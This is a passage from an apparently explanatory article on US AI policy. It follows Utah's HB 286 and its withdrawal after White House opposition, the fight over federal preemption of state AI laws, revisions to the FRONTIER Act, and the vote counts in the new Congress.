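State lawmakers answer that they acted because Congress didn't, and that a freeze would leave them unable to respond to new dangers. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted technology companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said the June draft turned the present minimum standard into a federal maximum.

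Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, signed the letter after running into federal opposition himself. His bill, HB 286, used California's thresholds for computing and revenue. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation. It would also have required a child protection plan for chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach.

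Fiefia's AI bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, however, the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia withdrew the bill, which died in the Senate. In June he beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he will join the Senate.

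Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. Utah lawmakers are also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would block most of the bill, but not the child protection plan. Under Trahan's revision, the other provisions could still apply wherever they were stricter than federal law.

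The White House opposed HB 286 even though the bill copied much of its structure from a law already in force, which weakens the claim that the problem is inconsistency among state laws. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the administration asks for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and opposes a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. It seems to object to the duties at least as much as to the number of states imposing them.

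But at the panel in December, Fiefia said that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over matters such as children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That position is in tension with HB 286, because most of its requirements for developers fall within the area he would leave to Washington. On the same panel, Alan Butler, the executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggested a way to resolve this. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which courts could settle any direct conflicts between state and federal law in the ordinary way.

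### The votes in the new Congress

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has instead been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him, because he has not signed on to her changes. These include floor preemption, expanded incident reporting, and disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any version that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

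The midterm elections in November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. A federal law therefore needs some Republican support, but with floor preemption, Republicans and the industry would lose much of what they hoped to gain from one.

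Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House and wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The three panelists disagreed about preemption but largely agreed about timing. Butler didn't expect a law within a year, Fiefia wasn't confident of a comprehensive one, and Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would go very far. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the Accord's first deadline.
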